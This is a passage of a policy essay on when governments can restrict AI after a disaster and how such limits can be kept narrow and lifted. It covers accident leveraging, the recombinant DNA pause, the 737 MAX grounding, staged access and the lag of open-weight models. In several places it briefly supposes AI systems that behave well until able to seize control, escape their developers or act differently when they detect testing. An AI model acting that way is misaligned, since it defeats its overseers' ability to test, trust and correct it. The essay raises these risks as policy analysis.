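The contradiction comes from the threshold. The cost-benefit test has no threshold, so it gives the same result for one release as for all two hundred. If each release saves a million lives and adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of killing 8 billion people, it causes 800,000 deaths on average and passes. All two hundred together save 200 million lives and cause about 158 million deaths on average, so they pass too. But the results match only if the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each release. Vredenburgh describes dangers that build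 up as systems come to depend on one another, as when banks reduced their cash reserves for decades and relied on loans from other banks until a shock hit them all. Then the danger of one more model depends on how many are already in use, and a regulator who tests it alone will underestimate the harm.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the objection as a point about politics, but they think an ideal application of the principle would still require a ban at some point. They argue that AI development this year makes development next year more likely, because people build the technology deeper into society, so a government should count those later risks when it decides about this year's development. They also argue that a risk that grows every year must eventually pass any limit, even if nobody can identify when.

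The first part of this reply is a good reason to consider releases together. The second part leaves a practical problem: a government that cannot tell when the risk passes the limit does not know when to act. A disaster gives it an occasion to act and makes legislators consider the technology as a whole instead of the latest model. But the disaster may come years after the risk passes the limit, or well before.

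### Accident leveraging

Accident leveraging means using a past accident to win support for a ban on the research that led to it. Cappelen and colleagues propose it as an alternative to preventing accidents, the usual aim of AI safety work. Their argument rests on a hypothetical case they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system that could have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more capable. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same safety technology and destroys humanity.

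Cappelen and colleagues conclude that much safety research has a hidden drawback, because it lowers the chance of a ban. Suppose the city has 100,000 people, its destruction would raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and a ban would cut the risk of extinction by ten points. Counting only lives, saving the city would save 100,000 people but lose 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 8 million, on average by making a ban less likely. If the city's destruction would raise the chance of a ban by only 0.01 points, that loss falls to 80,000 lives and saving the city is better. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and neither calculation includes the benefits people would forgo under a ban. They accept that their argument does not imply that any given accident should go ahead, since preventing it may hardly affect the chance of a ban and certainly spares the victims.

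They also argue that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making companies liable after an accident to requiring licenses for models beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. They add that such people should blame the AI industry as a whole rather than a few bad actors.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to do nothing to prevent AI accidents in the hope that one will lead to a ban. They argue that this makes serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come, and that may not be necessary if it does. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could present a small accident as a technical glitch, while one that nearly caused extinction might come too late. Someone who had done nothing to prevent accidents would also have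 little credibility when calling for a ban after one.

Their main practical objection is that there may be no warning. A dangerous AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to take control, in which case the first serious accident would leave no chance to respond. Vredenburgh similarly argues that when dangers build up gradually, economies and institutions may absorb every small failure until they reach a tipping point, so no earlier accident would be bad enough to prompt a ban.

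She also has a moral objection. A regulator who fears extinction but knows that a ban cannot pass might demand few safety measures, hoping that an accident will change people's minds. The victims' suffering is part of this regulator's plan, so the regulator uses them as a mere means to help others. A regulator who relaxed the rules to promote economic growth would not be using the victims this way, at least according to the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm. But that regulator would not be trying to bring about a ban, so humanity's survival would depend on luck.

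Cappelen and colleagues reply that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They want to put more effort into turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened. They also deny that they support allowing accidents in the morally important sense, in which people allow an accident if they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help. Everyone allows accidents in a looser sense, since nobody does everything they can to prevent them.

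This is a good defence of campaigners. A group that drafts a bill and waits for a disaster has harmed nobody, and Senator Kefauver did much the same with drug law before thalidomide. But the defence does not cover the regulator in Vredenburgh's example, because the public does expect a regulator to prevent accidents. A legislature that chose liability over licensing so that accidents would still happen could be criticised for the same reason. The critics are therefore more convincing about weakening prevention, and Cappelen and colleagues are more convincing about using accidents that nobody wanted.

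The Crucial Scenario also assumes that nobody learns from the failed attack. A safety technology that stopped an AI system from destroying a city would presumably leave a record of the attempt. The bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in suggests that publishing such near misses could provide some warning without the deaths, though probably less than a destroyed city would.

Even a campaigner who had no part in an accident can misuse it. Sunstein points out that well-meaning politicians can exploit probability neglect as easily as selfish ones. If one careless company caused the accident, it is weak evidence against the rest of the industry, and campaigners who followed the advice to blame everyone would be asking the public to believe more than the evidence supports. A campaigner may honestly say that the accident shows what AI can do and that other evidence points to worse dangers,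 but the argument for the ban must then rest mostly on that other evidence.

### Using unrest over automation instead

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using a different harm, mass unemployment, to win a ban. If AI replaced workers quickly, labour unions, small businesses and much of the public could turn against it, and unions might coordinate across borders better than a small group of AI safety experts could. Companies would also find it harder to dismiss millions of lost jobs as a glitch.

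The shock would have to be fast. If jobs disappeared slowly, governments could quiet opposition with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects. They call these strategies "at the very least, ethically dubious". They also warn that unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, help authoritarian parties and raise the risk of war.

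Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest over jobs would produce a lasting ban. They know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired by worries about automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought the introduction of machinery, failed. Discontented workers in the United States would also have little influence over China, and a country that kept using AI would gain an economic lead. Fast automation would also make the economy more dependent on AI just as more people came to want a ban.

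Sterri and Skjelbred argue that their strategy is less objectionable than accident leveraging because society normally lets firms replace workers with machines, largely on the ground that almost everyone benefits in the long run. That defence does not support a plan to ban the technology before most of those benefits arrive. The plan also depends on workers' suffering, so Vredenburgh's objection applies here too. Job losses are evidence that AI can do people's work, but that ability is a poor guide to whether it can cause a catastrophe. A movement angry about unemployment might well demand limits on using AI in offices and factories, while laboratories continued to research more dangerous models.

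## How can a restriction be kept narrow and lifted in time?

A restriction that is right in the month after a disaster may be wrong two years later, once engineers have fixed the fault or anyone can download the capability. Governments often keep such rules anyway. Most of the restrictions that ended on time were tied to a stated danger and came with a way to check whether it had passed.

### The regulatory ratchet

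The best-known account of why emergency rules last is economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which studies how the US government grew during the two world wars and the Depression. In each crisis the government took on new powers and afterwards gave up only some of them, so it ended up larger than its earlier growth would have predicted. Rules made in a crisis also tend to stay or tighten after it has passed, which is called the regulatory ratchet. Higgs argues that powers last partly because agencies and firms defend rules that benefit them, and partly because courts and voters get used to a power once someone has used it. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a law Congress had passed in 1917 to restrict trade with wartime enemies.

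Americans got rid of wartime rationing and most price controls within about two years of victory in 1945, because shoppers felt the burden every day. Users of a withdrawn AI model would also complain, but patients would not know that a limit on research had kept a cure from being developed. Limits on research are therefore more likely to outlast their purpose than limits on products.

A **sunset clause** ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, so those who want to keep the law must win a new vote. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, expired in 2004 because Congress did not act. But legislators often renew laws without much thought. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in December 2005, and Congress then made 14 of them permanent. The deadline was more useful for one of the other two, which let the government demand business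 records. In 2013 the public learned that officials were using it to collect telephone records in bulk, and when the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended that practice.

Presidents can also keep restrictions in place after the law authorizing them expires. The main American export-control law lapsed in August 2001, and successive presidents kept its rules in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and renewing it annually. Congress replaced the law in 2018 with one that has no expiry date, and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models relied on that system.

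**Review dates** require legislators to look at the evidence but don't end the rule automatically. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its powers and also required a vote in the House of Commons every six months. The vote covered all the temporary powers together, so members who disliked one of them had to accept it or reject them all. An AI law could avoid this by putting each restricted capability to a separate vote.

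The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the technology advances. On the estimates given earlier, a compute cap set at 1% of the dangerous model's training compute would fail after one to five years. A first review after five years could therefore come up to four years after the cap had stopped working.

**Stated conditions for lifting** a rule tie its end to evidence instead of a date. They help only if someone can meet them and someone else can check that they have been met. **Limits on particular uses** reduce the damage if all the other measures fail, because a narrow rule that stays too long blocks fewer benefits than a broad one.

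### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, scientists wrote a restriction on recombinant DNA experiments that regulators later relaxed almost completely. Researchers had learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread the genes.

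In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop other genetics research. The pause was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

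About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to put off a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

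The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976, which bound the scientists it funded and set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year breeding a suitably weak strain of *E. coli*, which needed nutrients it could not find in the gut. Some people thought the rules were too lax. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them.

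Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. Other work suggested that bacteria sometimes pick up foreign DNA in nature. NIH scientists tested Berg's worry directly in a maximum-containment laboratory by putting the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus and mostly did not infect the mice.

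NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in stages from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only the simplest precautions. It could do this by revising its own guidelines because Congress had passed none of the more than a dozen bills introduced in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research. The local safety committees that the guidelines set up still exist, so some of the oversight has remained.

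The strict rules did hinder some useful research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to use a P4 room at a military laboratory in England, and the attempt failed because of contamination. Genentech avoided the problem by building the gene chemically, which the strictest rules did not cover. American diabetics could buy the resulting insulin from 1982.

No epidemic followed after the rules were loosened, which is better evidence that the original danger was small than the lack of an epidemic under strict rules. Nobody could have known in 1974 that the danger was small. The scientists learned this because the rules let them do risky experiments under containment. A total ban would have kept them from resolving the uncertainty that justified it, and a ban on studying dangerous AI models could do the same.

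The case is a hopeful precedent, but it was easier. No accident had frightened the public, no company depended on the technology, and one agency funded much of the American research. The scientists also largely set their own rules and left biological weapons off the agenda. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 took three years to lift and later led to further restrictions.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

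Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. Investigators traced both accidents to flight-control software that relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

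The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return in November 2020, after 20 months, under public conditions. Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors, act only once each time it detected a problem, and never overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install the changes, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator. European regulators reached their own decision two months later, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

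The grounding was narrow because older 737s kept flying, so most travellers lost little. It also shows the limits of fixing one identified fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The software repair had been sound, but it gave no evidence of how carefully Boeing's factory assembled aircraft.

### Can AI developers name and verify a fix?

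Developers can repair some faults in AI systems. The filter that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned is the closest AI equivalent of the Boeing repair, because it addressed one known method of getting around the safeguards, though people might still find another.

Nobody can yet offer even this much for models that pursue the wrong aims. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), which tests advanced models for the government, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risks. Its directors said there are "no known methods" for making a model behave consistently as its developers want, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also found no reliable evidence that today's techniques would keep more capable systems safe. Boeing's engineers could read and rewrite the faulty instructions, but a model's behaviour comes from training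 and is spread over billions of numbers that no engineer wrote.

Testing alone cannot show that a restriction is safe to lift. If a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out, at that confidence level, only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. A model that handles a billion requests a day could pass that test and still fail 300,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers look for cases the testers missed, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

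The conditions for lifting an AI restriction would therefore have to depend on what caused the disaster. If criminals had used one known trick, regulators could require a filter, let outsiders try to break the filter for a month, and then allow the model back. If a model had escaped its developers' control, the condition might be a much lower rate of escapes in contained tests, along with outside monitoring after release. That would be a weaker condition than the one Boeing had to meet, but a law that demanded proof of safety would amount to a permanent ban.

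### Staged access and adaptation buffers

Staged access avoids part of the problem by releasing a model to some people before it is known to be safe for everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. One flaw it found, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the announcement, which suggests that repairing flaws took longer than finding them.

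Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had described the reasoning behind such a release a year earlier, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A new capability first appears in a few very expensive models, then becomes cheaper and spreads. She doubts governments can prevent this spread without extreme measures, but they can expect a delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, and use it to prepare. For a model that helps with pathogens, they might expand DNA screening and disease monitoring before ordinary users can get the same help.

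A restriction meant as a buffer, to give defenders time to repair flaws, can end once the harm it prevents falls to the value of the benefits it blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit on a hacking capability prevents 400 deaths a month at first and blocks benefits worth 100 lives every month. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months and the harm falls in proportion, the limit prevents 200 deaths a month after two months and 100 after four, when it should end. If defenders made no repairs, the limit would keep preventing 400 deaths a month, and there would never be a good time to lift it.

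### How long does a limit on leading models hold?

The buffer ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures for how many days open models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The shorter lag is the one that matters for a restriction, because an attacker needs only one good model.

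The gap between open and closed models seems to be wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute tested two other open models and measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can finish.

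Suppose a leading model causes a disaster and a government then restricts leading models but not open ones. The table shows how many days would pass before an open model caught up, depending on how long after the leading model's release the restriction began.

| Measured lag | Starts at release | Starts after 30 days | Starts after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 93 days (Raschka) | 93 | 63 | 3 |
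| Task length, 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 134 | 104 | 44 |
| Hacking, 4–7 months (AI Security Institute) | 122–213 | 92–183 | 32–123 |
| Hacking, 6–7 months (Barry) | 183–213 | 153–183 | 93–123 |

An export-control letter can take effect within hours, but the select-agent law that followed the anthrax letters took eight months, longer than any lag in the table. If defenders again fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months after the model's release, about a third would be left after 93 days and a tenth after six and a half months.

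The lag could lengthen under a restriction, because some open developers train on the answers of leading models and would have less to learn from if those models were offline. Keeping a model in-house for a while also adds that time to the buffer, if defenders can use the model in the meantime. But benchmark scores may miss skills that matter to attackers, in which case an open model could be dangerous before it appears to have caught up.

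Legislators could require a review of the restriction when a comparable open model is released, since limiting hosted models would then prevent little harm while still forgoing benefits. But this would let a foreign company end an American restriction by releasing such a model. The alternative is to restrict open weights too. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban would not have covered Chinese developers.

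### Proposals on the table

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, two days before the export controls hit his company, he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases.

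Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out a new plan with five parts. Companies near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release, or the training itself. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A model that reached a capability threshold would be stopped unless its developer had made matching progress in safety.

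The waiting period is the narrowest of these. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, during which only the model's use for AI research would be restricted and customers would keep all other uses. The restriction also expires automatically. If a company trained a new leading model every four months, a 90-day wait would let it use each one for AI research for about one month before its successor arrived, compared with about three and a half months under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. During the wait, the company could keep using the previous model, so the rule would slow AI research without stopping it. Anthropic's own version exempts work on safety and security. Inspectors might find that exemption hard to police, because similar experiments can make a model safer or more capable.

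Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company can decide for itself when the filters are good enough. Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

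Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. The blogger Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but considers even Anthropic's highest safety standards "woefully inadequate". Letting states go further would make a restriction harder to lift, because state rules could remain after Congress repealed its own. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. Applying the rules only to models near the frontier partly answers this objection, but it also exempts the open models that follow a few months behind.

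OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The proposal therefore includes a stated condition for lifting the limits, as with the 737 MAX. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should sit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits.

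OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Every laboratory can calculate this score, which would make a shared limit easier to check. But perplexity measures general ability, so a limit based on it would hold back medical research as much as hacking. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly in how much damage they could do to a power grid.

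Britain's plan relies on agreement between governments. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists them: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These are aims, and they don't specify what would trigger a restriction or how to decide when to end it, though the AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China.

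Burnham's government wants this international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had identified ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous AI and the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

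China has gone furthest in writing down how to respond to an AI emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national plan of February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for companies sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and divide the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if tests show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A restriction planned this way can be narrower than one improvised in a crisis, because planners have time to decide which uses to spare.

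Chinese law also requires governments to end emergency measures once they have controlled or removed the threat. But officials judged for themselves when that condition was met, and the country's COVID-19 restrictions lasted almost three years.

### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should focus mostly on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents, rather than on what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly.

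Part of their argument is that a model lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be marketing or fraud. The email provider and the recipient's bank have more information about which it is, so defences belong there. Another part of the argument is that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates new weaknesses. If most of the economy relies on two or three models, one flaw can affect everybody, and those companies gain a great deal of power. Resilience also helps whether or not the feared danger is real, and unlike a restriction, it doesn't have to be lifted later. A hospital that has repaired its software, for example, is also safer from ordinary criminals.

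They support measures that help governments learn what is happening, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But they oppose restricting the technology because of risks that nobody can estimate well, since the restriction can itself make things worse.

Developments in 2026 count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, at least in some places. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued the September usage of its AI research agents at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Attackers can also use AI before whole industries adopt it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham told Parliament there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the ministry that pays British benefits and pensions. His government responded largely as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, with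 a review of every department's defences and a £500 million budget for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

A short restriction can provide some of the time needed to build resilience, but whether it provides enough depends on the threat. A software company can release a fix within days, though hospitals and water companies may take months or years to install it. Vaccines take longer to develop than software fixes. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, which was a record. If open models with a dangerous biological capability followed the leading ones by three to seven months, they would arrive before a vaccine developed even at that speed was ready.
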